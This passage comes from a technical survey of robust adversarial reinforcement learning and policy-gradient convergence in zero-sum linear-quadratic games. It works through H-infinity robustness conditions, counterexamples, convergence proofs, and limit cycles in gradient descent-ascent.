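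The small gain theorem justifies calling this condition robust. If the norm is below 1, the system remains stable when any stable unmodelled effect feeds the output back into the disturbance, as long as the effect does not amplify the signal. The effect may be nonlinear and have its own memory. This guarantee does not hold at K = −4.6, where even a disturbance proportional to the state, with L above 2.467, can destabilize the system.

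For systems with many variables, the bounded real lemma connects the H-infinity norm to the Riccati equation. For a stabilizing K, it states that the norm is below 1 exactly when there is a positive definite matrix P that makes a certain matrix M(P, K) negative definite. A standard optimization program can search for this P. In the one-variable system,

M = [ 1 + K² − (1 − a₀²)P, −0.15a₀P ; −0.15a₀P, 0.0225P − 2.0736 ],

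where the semicolon separates the two rows. For K = −6.6 we can take P = 65. The diagonal entries are then −15.7 and −0.61, the off-diagonal entries are 2.63, and the determinant is about 2.7. Negative diagonal entries and a positive determinant make a 2 × 2 symmetric matrix negative definite, so K = −6.6 passes. The determinant of M is always minus the left-hand side of the quadratic above. At K = −4.6 that left-hand side is positive for every P, so no P can work.

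### A frozen adversary that pays the protagonist

Starting from a robustly stabilizing policy avoids the first failure but not a second one. Zhang and colleagues start from K = −6.6 and L = 0, and give each player 100 natural-gradient updates per turn at a learning rate of 0.005. The adversary goes first and converges to its best response, L = −2.5606. L is negative because a₀ is −0.27, which means the protagonist already overshoots, and the adversary makes the overshoot larger. The growth factor becomes −0.65, so the system is still stable.

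RARL now freezes the adversary at this L and trains the protagonist. The cost of a step is (1 − 2.0736L² + K²)x², or about (K² − 12.6)x². The protagonist is in effect solving an LQR problem in which the weight on the state is −12.6 instead of 1. A large state has become a source of income, because the frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the state and pays a penalty each time. Raising K from −6.6 changes the cost as follows:

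| K | a | K² − 12.6 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | 31.0 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| −3 | 0.97 | −3.6 | −54 |
| −2.95 | 0.99 | −3.9 | −169 |

As K rises, the protagonist damps the state less and uses less control effort. Above K = −3.55, the adversary's penalties exceed all of the protagonist's, so a state that decays slowly gives the protagonist a lower total cost than one that decays quickly. The cost goes to minus infinity at K = −2.92, where the state stops shrinking. As in the first failure, Zhang and colleagues find that a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ does not help. Someone watching only the cost would see the protagonist improve faster and faster until the system became unstable.

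Bu and colleagues note that when Q − LᵀRwL has a negative part, the protagonist's best policy may be one that does not stabilize the system. A negative weight does not guarantee this. At the equilibrium, the weight 1 − 2.0736L² is −0.62, yet the protagonist still has a well-defined best response. Holding the state constant there takes a gain of at least 4.07 in size, which adds 16.6 to the cost per step for each unit of x², far more than the 0.62 that the negative weight subtracts. At L = −2.5606, holding the state constant adds only 8.6, while the negative weight subtracts 12.6. The control cost is lower here because the frozen adversary's push has the opposite sign to the system's natural growth and offsets part of it.

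Training both players to completion doesn't always fail. Suppose each player switches to its exact best response in turn, with the adversary first. Three starts inside the robustly stabilizing range lead to three different outcomes:

- From K = −6, the adversary's best response is L = 0, and the protagonist's gain then goes to −5.20, −5.66 and −5.41, closing in on the equilibrium.
- From K = −6.5, the adversary moves to L = −1.66, and the protagonist answers with K = −4.31. This gain is stabilizing but not robustly stabilizing, so the adversary has no best response on its next turn.
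- From K = −6.6, the protagonist has no best response on its first turn.

The protagonist that was robust at −6.5 thus loses its robustness by adapting fully to one particular adversary. Taking only one small protagonist step against each fully trained adversary avoids this if the protagonist's initial policy is robustly stabilizing.

### Objections to the example

A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. This matters more for the positive results than for the counterexamples. Pinto and colleagues' training loop applies to linear systems too, so a failure there shows that the loop has no general guarantee. The linear model also covers some nonlinear behaviour, because w can be any function of the state, including the error of a linear approximation. The resulting guarantee holds only while that error is small enough for the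 H-infinity bound.

RARL as people use it also differs from this setup in that simulated training runs have a finite length and the adversary's force is capped instead of penalized. The finite length offers little protection. If we apply the Riccati equation backwards one step at a time from the end of a run, with K = −4.6 and a final cost of x², the worst-case cost is 196x₀² for six steps and infinite for seven. Wu, Barakat and colleagues (2023) study runs of fixed length in *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence*, and they therefore need the same kind of Riccati condition on K.

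With a cap on |w|, the adversary can do only bounded damage. At K = −4.6, the state eventually stays within 0.15/0.37, or about 0.41, times the cap. The protagonist also cannot lower its cost by exploiting the penalty term, but it can still adapt too closely to a frozen adversary. If we leave the penalty out of the protagonist's cost, its best response to L = −1.66 moves from K = −4.31 to K = −4.58, which is still outside the robustly stabilizing range. The example is therefore good evidence that full adaptation can undo robustness, but weaker evidence that a capped adversary would make a robot's state grow without limit.

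A second reviewer objected to the robust stability condition itself, which they saw as an assumption that made an intermediate term easy to handle. The reviewer wanted a condition on A, B and C instead, and a rigorous proof that the condition was necessary. After the authors replied, the reviewer was still dissatisfied with the explanation of the assumptions.

The condition restricts the starting controller, not the system. In the example, A, B and C stay the same while K = −6 meets the condition and K = −4.6 does not, so no condition on those matrices alone could distinguish the two cases. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the condition is "almost necessary" for the adversary's problem to have a finite answer, and cite a textbook. For the one-variable system, the calculation above shows that the adversary can raise the cost without limit when K is outside the range from −6.66 to −4.95.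 The word "almost" covers the two end points, where the worst-case cost is finite but the adversary can only approach it.

Zhang and colleagues report that gradient descent-ascent sometimes converges from a start that violates the condition, presumably because the protagonist moves to a safer gain before the adversary has fully exploited the first one. A direct search over stabilizing controllers can also repair a start like K = −4.6 before adversarial training begins. Guo and Hu (2022) prove in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* that such a search can reach the lowest attainable H-infinity norm.

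## When does policy gradient provably reach the equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game?

The training loop causes the failures from K = −4.6 and K = −6.6. The game has a single equilibrium, which under standard conditions is the only stable pair of gains at which both gradients are zero. Three algorithms published in 2019 and 2020 provably reach it when the gradients are exact. In each, one player takes one step at a time, and the other moves to its best response between steps.

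### Where the gradients vanish

Let P be the solution of the Lyapunov equation for a stable pair (K, L), and let Σ be the expected sum of xxᵀ over a run. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, derive gradients that we can rearrange as

∇K C = 2[Ru K − BᵀP(A − BK − CL)] Σ,

∇L C = 2[−Rw L − CᵀP(A − BK − CL)] Σ.

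Each bracket measures the trade-off between the immediate cost of a player's own action and that action's effect on all later costs. If the starting states vary in every direction, Σ is invertible, so a gradient is zero only when its bracket is zero. The natural gradient leaves out Σ.

In the one-variable system, the brackets vanish when K = −0.45Pa and 2.0736L = 0.15Pa. Putting both into the equations for a and P leaves

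0.1916P² − 6.4816P − 1 = 0,

which has the roots 33.97 and −0.154. The first root is the equilibrium. The second gives a growth factor of 2.78, so it belongs to an unstable pair, and no stable pair other than the equilibrium has two zero gradients.

Bu and colleagues use a subtraction to show that this is no accident. Suppose two pairs of gains both satisfy the stationarity conditions, with costs P₁ and P₂ and growth factors a₁ and a₂. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

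P₁ − P₂ = a₁a₂(P₁ − P₂).

If both pairs are stable, a₁a₂ is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so P₁ = P₂ and the gains are equal. This argument does not rule out the unstable root above, because that root's growth factor is the reciprocal of the equilibrium's (0.3595 × 2.782 = 1). The same argument works with the matrix version of the identity. Zhang, Yang and Başar reach their result by a related argument, assuming that P is positive definite and −Rw + CᵀPC is invertible.

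Because the stationary point is unique, an algorithm that converges to a stable pair has found the equilibrium. Uniqueness does not guarantee convergence, however. The game f = xy also has only one stationary point, and gradient descent-ascent never converges to it. The problem is also not convex in K or concave in L. At K = −4.6, for instance, P rises faster and faster as L increases, so it is not concave. A proof must still show that the algorithm converges and that the system stays stable on the way.

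### Small steps for the adversary

Zhang, Yang and Başar let the adversary take the single steps. Against a fixed L, the protagonist faces an LQR problem in which the weight on the state is Q − LᵀRwL. As long as this weight is positive definite, gradient descent solves the problem at a linear rate, which means that the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step. Their algorithm, the projected nested gradient, repeats two moves:

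1. Train the protagonist to its best response K(L).
2. Move L along ∇L C(K(L), L), then project it back to the nearest point at which Q − LᵀRwL is at least ζI, where ζ is a small positive constant.

The adversary can ignore the protagonist's reaction when it computes its gradient, because the protagonist's gradient is zero at K(L) and a small change in K therefore has no first-order effect on the cost. The projection keeps the adversary weak enough for the protagonist's problem to remain an ordinary LQR problem, so every pair (K(L), L) stays stable.

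After N steps, the average squared length of the adversary's updates, each divided by the learning rate, is at most proportional to 1/N. Close to the equilibrium, the error shrinks at a linear rate. The linear rate requires the equilibrium to lie inside the projection set, so Zhang, Yang and Başar assume that Q − L\*ᵀRwL\* is positive definite.

The one-variable system violates this assumption because its weight at L\* = 0.8834 is −0.62. The projection allows only gains of magnitude below 1/1.44 = 0.694, so the adversary's gain rises to about 0.69 and stays there. Its updates still shrink to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but only because the projection undoes them. The protagonist ends at K = −5.44 instead of −5.4957.

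Bu and colleagues object that the assumption is not standard in the literature on linear-quadratic games and that the algorithm needs to know a suitable ζ in advance. The example supports their objection, although the worst-case cost at K = −5.44 is 34.02, only about 0.1% above the equilibrium's 33.97.

Bu and colleagues also object that a gain L inside the projection set might leave the protagonist with a system it cannot stabilize. The proof by Zhang, Yang and Başar contains an answer. For every L in the set, the protagonist's cost is positive at every nonzero state, and under the equilibrium gain K\* the total cost is at most the value of the game, whatever the adversary does. Because this total is finite, the state converges to zero, so K\* stabilizes the system against every L in the set.

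The projection turned out to be unnecessary in simulation. Zhang, Yang and Başar left it out when they simulated two systems with three state variables, one that satisfies the assumption and one that narrowly violates it, with a smallest eigenvalue of −0.0011. On the second system, nested, alternating and simultaneous updates all reached the equilibrium, although the cost no longer approached its equilibrium value steadily.

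### Dropping the projection

Bu and colleagues prove convergence without a projection. In their main version, the adversary is the leader, which takes single steps, and the other player is the follower, which best-responds. The adversary uses either natural gradient steps or quasi-Newton steps, which also divide the natural gradient by an estimate of the curvature.

The proof requires the adversary's learning rate to be small enough relative to the curvature. The cost matrix P from the previous round then satisfies an inequality which guarantees that the protagonist still has a stabilizing best response, at a cost no lower than before. The cost matrices therefore never fall from one round to the next, and they converge because the value of the game bounds them from above. This argument needs the whole matrix P to rise, but an ordinary gradient step only raises the average cost over starting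 states, so the proof does not cover an adversary that uses plain gradients.

In the one-variable system, the quasi-Newton method gets L correct to four digits in two steps. At the starting point L = 0, the protagonist's best response is K = −5.20. The adversary's bracket is then 1.734 and the curvature is 1.977, so the first step goes to L = 1.734/1.977 = 0.877. The second step reaches 0.8834. The first step takes L past 0.694, beyond which the protagonist's state weight is negative. Bu and colleagues prove separately that gradient methods still find the protagonist's best response in that region, provided a stabilizing one exists.

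With natural gradient steps, the sum of the squared gradients over all rounds is finite, which gives a rate of 1/N in the worst case and a linear rate near the equilibrium. Quasi-Newton steps converge quadratically, meaning each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one. The two methods take identical steps in the one-variable system at the recommended learning rates, because dividing by the curvature matrix is then the same as dividing by its largest eigenvalue. They differ when the adversary's curvature varies with direction.

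An adversary-led method is easy to start because L = 0 usually works, but each intermediate protagonist has only learned to resist the current adversary. If Rw were 1.2 instead of 2.0736, the game would still have an equilibrium, but the first response, K = −5.20, would have an H-infinity norm of 1.13. If training stopped there, a stronger adversary could destabilize the system.

Bu and colleagues show that the protagonist can lead instead. Which player may lead depends on which of two matrix inequalities holds at the equilibrium. Both hold in the one-variable system, so either player may lead there. When the protagonist leads, the starting K must be one to which the adversary has a best response, which is essentially the robust stability condition.

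### Small steps for the protagonist

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) build on that condition. In their double loop, the adversary trains to its best response from a stabilizing start such as L = 0, and then the protagonist takes one natural-gradient step. This corresponds to N₁ = 1 and a very large N₂ in the original training loop. They prove that if the first K is robustly stabilizing, every later K is too, and that K converges to K\* at a rate of 1/N.

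Robust stability survives even though the worst-case cost is no barrier at the edge of the safe range. For one state variable we can see why with a short calculation. Let P be the worst-case cost of the current gain K, and let

P̃ = P Rw / (Rw − C²P),

which adds the effect of the adversary's best push in the coming step. Suppose the protagonist used a new gain K′ for one step and then went back to K, with the adversary responding as well as it could throughout. The worst-case cost would be

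h(K′) = 1 + K′² + (2.7 + 0.45K′)² P̃.

As a function of K′, h(K′) is a parabola that equals P at K′ = K, and the protagonist's natural gradient is its slope there. Zhang, Hu and Başar allow learning rates up to 1/(2(Ru + B²P̃)), the rate that takes K′ to the bottom of the parabola. Every permitted step therefore makes h(K′) smaller than P, unless K is already the equilibrium. The inequality P > h(K′) is the one in the bounded real lemma, with the old P as the certificate for the new gain, so K′ is robustly stabilizing.

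From K = −6.6, where P = 54.1 and P̃ = 131, the bottom of the parabola is at K′ = −5.78, with h = 35.7. Taking the largest permitted step each time, the protagonist goes through these gains:

| Step | K | Worst-case cost P | H-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.6 | 54.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −5.78 | 35.0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | −5.52 | 34.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −5.496 | 33.97 | 0.75 |

From this starting point, fully adapting the protagonist to a frozen adversary made the system unstable. By contrast, h accounts for the adversary's reaction to K′, whereas a frozen adversary keeps the same policy when the protagonist changes.

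Control theorists call this property implicit regularization because the direction of the protagonist's steps keeps it within bounds, without the added penalty used in ordinary regularization. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, point out that this property depends on the algorithm as well as the problem, unlike the protection from the cost barrier in LQR. The known proofs cover natural-gradient and Gauss-Newton steps, but plain gradient steps can leave the safe set even when the gradients are exact.

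The three algorithms compare as follows, with the adversary as the leader in the middle column:

| | Projected nested gradient | Leader-follower | Double loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player taking single steps | adversary | adversary | protagonist |
| Start | L in the projection set | L with a stabilizing best response | robustly stabilizing K |
| Extra assumption | Q − L\*ᵀRwL\* positive definite | curvature condition at the equilibrium | none beyond the standard ones |
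| Worst-case speed | 1/N | 1/N, or quadratic with quasi-Newton | 1/N |
| Kept at every step | stable pair | stable pair | stable pair and robust K |

The last row is a reason to prefer the double loop for training a robust controller. An engineer can stop it at any step and keep a controller that withstands every adversary the game allows, but has to supply a robust controller at the start.

### Getting a robust start

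A controller that only stabilizes the system is much easier to find than a robust one. Zhang, Hu and Başar start with a stabilizing controller and make it robust by lowering its H-infinity norm until it is below 1. They estimate the slope of the norm by finite differences. For each entry of K, they evaluate the norm with the entry slightly raised and slightly lowered, and divide the change in the norm by the change in the entry. Then they move K a small step in the direction that reduces the norm.

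Zhang, Hu and Başar try this on the start that failed before, K = −4.6, with a step size of 0.007. The slope of the norm there is 1.34, so the first step moves K by about 0.009. By the formula for the norm, about 55 steps carry K past −4.95 into the robust range. They then switch to descent-ascent with one step per player and a learning rate of 0.005, and the gains converge quickly to the equilibrium. In a second experiment, on another system where training had failed, they had only noisy measurements of the norm, so they estimated its slope from random perturbations. After the repair, all three update schemes they tested converged.

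These are demonstrations on two systems. Zhang, Hu and Başar left a proof for future work, and Guo and Hu's theorem on direct search later provided one for a more careful version of the descent. The repair also requires evaluating the norm, which standard software can compute if a model is available. Otherwise, the engineer has to estimate it from experiments on the system.

### Searching without an adversary

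An engineer who can lower the norm to 1 could use direct H-infinity policy search, which keeps lowering the norm without training an adversary. In the one-variable system, this search ends at K = −6, where the norm reaches its minimum of 0.63.

That controller differs from the equilibrium, whose norm is 0.75. The equilibrium minimizes the worst-case total cost for a given penalty Rw on disturbances, while direct search minimizes the largest amplification of any disturbance. Direct search gives a larger safety margin, but its worst-case cost in the game is higher. At K = −6 that cost is 37, about 9% above the equilibrium's.

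The search is also awkward because the norm has a kink at its minimum. As K rises past −6, the worst disturbance switches from a reversing push to a constant one, and the slope of the norm jumps from −0.39 to 0.18. Gradient steps of fixed size therefore overshoot the minimum back and forth. In larger systems the norm is not convex in K either. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) describes direct search as more scalable and flexible than its alternatives but lacking in theoretical guarantees, and says work on its convergence rates has only recently begun. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth $H_\infty$ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (2026) deals with the harder case of a controller that sees only some measured outputs instead of the full state.

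### Learning from simulated runs

The theorems so far assume exact gradients, which require knowledge of A, B and C. Without a model, a player can estimate its gradient by trial. It adds a random perturbation U of fixed size r to its gain, runs the system, records the cost Ĉ, and averages

(d / r²) Ĉ U

over many runs, where d is the number of entries in the gain. For a single entry, U is r or −r, and the average tends to the familiar difference quotient [C(K + r) − C(K − r)]/(2r).

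Such estimates are dangerous near the edge of the safe range. At K = −6.6, a perturbation of 0.1 tests K = −6.7, to which the adversary has no best response. Errors in the estimated gradient can also move K outside the range. Implicit regularization with exact gradients keeps K inside it, but the proof for larger systems allows the safety margin to become arbitrarily small, and no fixed number of samples can guarantee an error that small.

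Zhang, Zhang and colleagues close this gap for runs of fixed length, in which each player has a separate gain for every time step. They show that the protagonist keeps a margin that does not shrink during training, so a finite number of runs is enough to stay within it. This gave the first bound on the sample complexity of policy gradient in zero-sum linear-quadratic games, meaning the amount of simulated data the players need to come within a given distance of the equilibrium. Wu, Barakat and colleagues then lowered this bound and proved that the last iterate converges.

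The 2021 paper also gives a practical reason to train an adversary even when the engineer only wants a cautious controller. In risk-sensitive control, the system has random noise and the controller minimizes

(2/β) log E[exp((β/2) × total cost)],

which punishes rare, very expensive runs more heavily than the plain average does. When β⁻¹I equals Rw and the noise has the matching covariance, the best gains for this problem are the protagonist's equilibrium gains in the game. Estimating the risk-sensitive objective directly from runs is hard, since the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate, and the matrix needed for the natural gradient cannot be read off the recorded states. In the game, both the cost and Σ are ordinary averages over runs. The adversary makes the problem easier to learn from data.

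### Does plain descent-ascent converge?

All of these guarantees rely on one player reaching its best response before the other moves. Simultaneous updates are simpler and cheaper, and near the equilibrium a direct calculation shows that they work. Let k and l be the small errors in K and L. At the equilibrium P has zero slope in both gains, so natural-gradient descent-ascent changes the errors by

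k′ = k − 2η(7.88k + 2.29l),

l′ = l − 2η(1.31l − 2.29k).

For small η, the squared distance k² + l² falls by about 4η(7.88k² + 1.31l²) per step. The cross terms cancel, as they do on the circular orbit of f = xy, but here each player's own curvature also pulls it inwards. At η = 0.005, the slowest error shrinks by about 2.2% per step. The cross terms also cancel in larger systems, where the matrices Ru + BᵀPB and Rw − CᵀPC replace the curvatures 7.88 and 1.31. Both matrices are positive definite under the standard assumptions, so descent-ascent with small enough steps converges from any start close enough to the equilibrium.

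For starting points farther from the equilibrium, the evidence is experimental. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that simultaneous updates with equal learning rates usually reached the equilibrium from a robustly stabilizing start, and that one adversary step per protagonist step also worked well. Training the adversary for several steps but stopping before it reached its best response was less reliable. In some cases, training from a robustly stabilizing start then failed to converge, or the policy lost its robustness. More adversary training is therefore not always safer, unless it continues until the adversary reaches its best response. They could not determine which starting points descent-ascent requires, and they listed its global convergence as an open problem. No proof for the zero-sum game seems to have appeared since.

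### Limit cycles in general-sum games

*Policy-gradient algorithms have no guarantees of convergence in linear quadratic games*, by Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), reports players settling into limit cycles, closed loops of gains that they repeat indefinitely. These games are general-sum, so the result does not cover a protagonist and an adversary with exactly opposed costs.

In a general-sum game, each player i minimizes its own cost, with its own weights Qᵢ and Rᵢ (*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, 2025). The cross terms in the calculation above then come from different cost functions and need not cancel. If they are large enough, they outweigh the players' own curvature, and gradient steps push nearby gains away from the equilibrium. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) describes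 the counterexamples as games in which policy gradient need not converge even locally. If a designer gives the adversary an objective that isn't the exact opposite of the protagonist's, for instance by adding a reward for realistic disturbances, the game becomes general-sum and local convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Policy gradient methods also provably converge in general-sum games under further restrictions. The same 2026 paper cites a proof that natural policy gradient converges globally in games of fixed length with any number of players. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies games in which a single function approximately tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. In these games, the number of steps needed to come within ε of an equilibrium grows only as log(1/ε). The players in effect descend that shared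 function, but a protagonist and its adversary have no such function.

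## Can training settle at a point that is not an equilibrium?

In the linear-quadratic game, if training converges to a stable pair of gains, that pair is the equilibrium. This is not guaranteed for neural policies, because their cost function can have many stationary points. Gradient descent-ascent can converge to some of these points even though one player could do better by changing its policy.

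### Local Nash and local minimax points

Let the protagonist choose x to minimize a cost f(x, y) and the adversary choose y to maximize it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, note that finding a global equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so the theory works with local versions. At a local Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*), neither player gains from a small change of its own:

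f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all x near x\* and y near y\*.

This definition treats the players as equals who move at the same time. In robust training the order matters, because the protagonist commits to a policy and the adversary then looks for the worst disturbance. Jin and colleagues define a local minimax point for this order. The adversary still has to be at a local maximum, but the protagonist now compares costs after the adversary has responded:

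f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y\*.

This must hold for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x\* and y\*. The function h sets how far the adversary may move in response, and it must shrink to zero as δ does.

When each player has one variable, second derivatives give a test. Let a be the second derivative of f in x, b the second derivative in y, and c the mixed derivative. A stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if a > 0 and b < 0. It is a local minimax point if b < 0 and a − c²/b > 0, where −c²/b is the curvature added by the adversary's response.

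The origin of f = −x² + 5xy − y² is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. If the adversary stays at y = 0, the cost is −x², so the protagonist can lower it by moving in either direction. But if the adversary plays its best response to x, y = 2.5x, the cost becomes 5.25x², which is minimized at x = 0. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point. For robustness, a local minimax point is the more useful target because the finished policy stays fixed while disturbances vary.

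### Stable points that are neither

Measure x and y from a stationary point. With small steps and equal learning rates, gradient descent-ascent near that point follows

dx/dt = −ax − cy and dy/dt = cx + by.

The matrix of coefficients, [ −a, −c ; c, b ], is the Jacobian of the dynamics. The point attracts nearby runs if both eigenvalues have negative real parts, which for a 2 × 2 matrix means a negative trace and a positive determinant:

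b < a and c² > ab.

A local Nash equilibrium with a > 0 and b < 0 always meets these conditions. A point where one player's curvature has the wrong sign can also meet them if the other player's curvature outweighs it and the interaction c is strong enough.

In a simple case of a construction by Jin and colleagues, the protagonist chooses x to minimise f = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and the adversary chooses y to maximise it. The origin is stable, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the distance to it shrinks by about 4% per step. But the origin is not an equilibrium. With x fixed at 0, f is y²/2, so y = 0 is the adversary's weakest attack, and it could raise f without limit by moving in either direction. The adversary stays there because the protagonist keeps adapting. If y rises to 1, the protagonist moves towards x = −1, where the adversary's gradient, 2x + y, is −1 and pushes y back down.

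This protection ends when training ends, because the protagonist then stays at x = 0 and no longer responds to a growing disturbance. A new adversary trained against the frozen protagonist, as in Pinto and colleagues' test, would soon find this weakness.

The origin of this game would be the right answer if the adversary had to commit first. Jin and colleagues therefore add a second pair of variables with the roles reversed:

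f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

The origin still attracts gradient descent-ascent, but it is not a local solution for either order of play.

Training can also move away from a local minimax point. The origin of −x² + 2xy − y²/2 is a local minimax point, but it is unstable at equal learning rates because b = −1 is larger than a = −2. A high enough learning rate for the adversary makes it stable. The origin of −x² + xy is also a local minimax point, but no ratio of learning rates makes it stable, because the objective has no curvature in the adversary's variable to damp the motion.

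### Which points can the players converge to?

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compare simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with its optimistic version, in which the protagonist's update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2η ∂f/∂x(xₜ, yₜ) + η ∂f/∂x(xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁),

and the adversary's has the signs reversed. They assume that f is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and that the learning rate η is small. From almost every starting point, neither method converges to an unstable stationary point. For the optimistic method, this also requires the matrix of second derivatives to be invertible everywhere.

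They also prove that, apart from borderline cases such as the function xy, every local Nash equilibrium is stable under gradient descent-ascent, and every point stable under gradient descent-ascent is also stable under the optimistic method. Neither converse is true, so both methods can settle at points that are not local Nash equilibria, and the optimistic method has at least as many of these points as gradient descent-ascent.

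Optimism is useful because it damps rotation around an equilibrium. On f = xy with η = 0.1, optimistic steps shrink the distance to equilibrium by about half a percent per step, whereas plain simultaneous steps increase it by the same amount. But optimism also damps rotation around other stationary points, which produces the extra points. For example, optimistic steps spiral into the origin of x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, where the adversary is at a local minimum, while plain steps spiral away from it.

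Daskalakis and Panageas built a polynomial that contains both kinds of point and ran each method from 10,000 random starts:

| Where the run ended | Gradient descent-ascent | Optimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Local Nash equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| Local minimax point, not Nash | 19% | 29% |
| Adversary at a local minimum | 0% | 25.8% |
| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

They count only the first row as a success. Near the point in the second row, the objective behaves like −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, so the point passes the minimax test because −0.25 + 0.36 is positive. By the minimax standard, which suits robust training, plain updates therefore succeeded from 97% of starts and optimistic updates from 64%. Which method is safer depends on the game, since optimistic updates did better in a second experiment with ten variables and a local Nash equilibrium planted at the origin. They reached that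 equilibrium from 87% of starts, compared with 79.3% for plain updates.

### One flow behind many algorithms

Some runs never settle at a point at all. To cover these, Hsieh and colleagues write a wide range of algorithms in one form. With z = (x, y) and V(z) = (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y), each takes the steps

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + γₙ [V(zₙ) + errorₙ],

where the step size γₙ shrinks towards zero. The form covers simultaneous, alternating, optimistic and negative-momentum updates, as well as methods that estimate gradients from function values. It also covers extragradient, which takes a trial step and then uses the gradient found there. The trial point is at a distance proportional to γₙ, so the resulting error vanishes as the steps shrink. Taking N₁ protagonist steps and N₂ adversary steps per turn only changes the players' relative speeds.

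All these algorithms eventually follow the flow dz/dt = V(z) if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n, and the gradient noise averages to zero with bounded variance. An attractor of the flow is a set that draws in every trajectory starting close enough to it. Hsieh and colleagues prove that an algorithm started near an attractor converges to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small enough. Unlike in single-network training, the attractor can be a cycle that contains no stationary point.

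### An attracting cycle

One of their examples adds a small term to the bilinear game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The flow is dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³), and its only stationary point is the origin. The squared distance from the origin, r² = x² + y², changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so over one lap the average rate is about

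εr²(1 − 3r²/4).

This is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. Runs therefore approach a cycle of radius about 1.15 from both sides, however small ε is. The methods that Hsieh and colleagues consider ended up as follows:

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent | cycle |
| Extragradient | cycle |
| Optimistic updates | cycle |
| Consensus optimization, which also penalizes large gradients | origin |
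| Adam, with or without extragradient steps | origin |

Extragradient converges in the game xy but not in the new game. On xy the flow moves in exact circles, so the algorithm's small errors determine whether the players drift inwards or outwards. Extragradient steps of size η shrink r² at a rate of about ηr². In the new game, this shrinkage balances the effect of the ε term at r² = (4/3)(1 − η/ε). For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the cycle has a radius of 1.10 under extragradient and 1.21 under simultaneous updates. Both approach the same cycle as η falls.

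Adam and consensus optimization do not find a solution either, because at the origin the adversary is at a local minimum: f(0, y) rises as y moves away from zero. This game has no equilibrium with a single x and a single y. The protagonist's best choice is x = 0, against which y = 1 and y = −1 are equally damaging and give f = ε/4. But at (0, 1) the slope in x is 1, so the protagonist moves away. This is an example of Jin and colleagues' point that a global minimax point need not be stationary. The cycle still does harm, because training saves whichever protagonist came last. For ε = 0.1, stopping when x is about 1.15 gives a worst-case f of 2.2 instead of 0.025.

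A second example has a stable stationary point that most runs never reach:

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

An unstable cycle surrounds the point near (0.08, 0.41) and keeps runs that start outside the cycle from reaching it. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point as a desirable solution. However, the second derivative in y there is about +0.37, so this adversary too is at a local minimum, and the point is not an equilibrium. The example does show that training can fail to reach a stable point, depending on where it starts.

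Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training. Their theorems assume shrinking step sizes, while practitioners often keep the step size constant. In their simulations with a constant step size of 0.01, simultaneous and extragradient updates still stayed close to the cycles.

### How hard is it to find a stationary point?

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) shows a limit on how well a better algorithm could avoid these traps. According to Hsieh and colleagues' summary, no method can reach a stationary point in polynomial time in every deterministic, constrained min-max game.

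The theorem concerns smooth functions with linear constraints on the variables. Approximate local solutions exist if the tolerance is loose enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. A companion result shows that any algorithm that uses only values of f and its gradient needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension, the required accuracy or one of the function's smoothness constants. Projected gradient descent needs only polynomially many for minimization under the same constraints.

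The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every such game, but not fast methods for particular families, such as the linear-quadratic game. It also does not predict how often training fails on a typical robot. The proof uses constraints under which one player's choice limits the other's. A cap on the adversary's force restricts only the adversary, so the theorem does not apply directly to RARL.

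### Networks that hide a convex game

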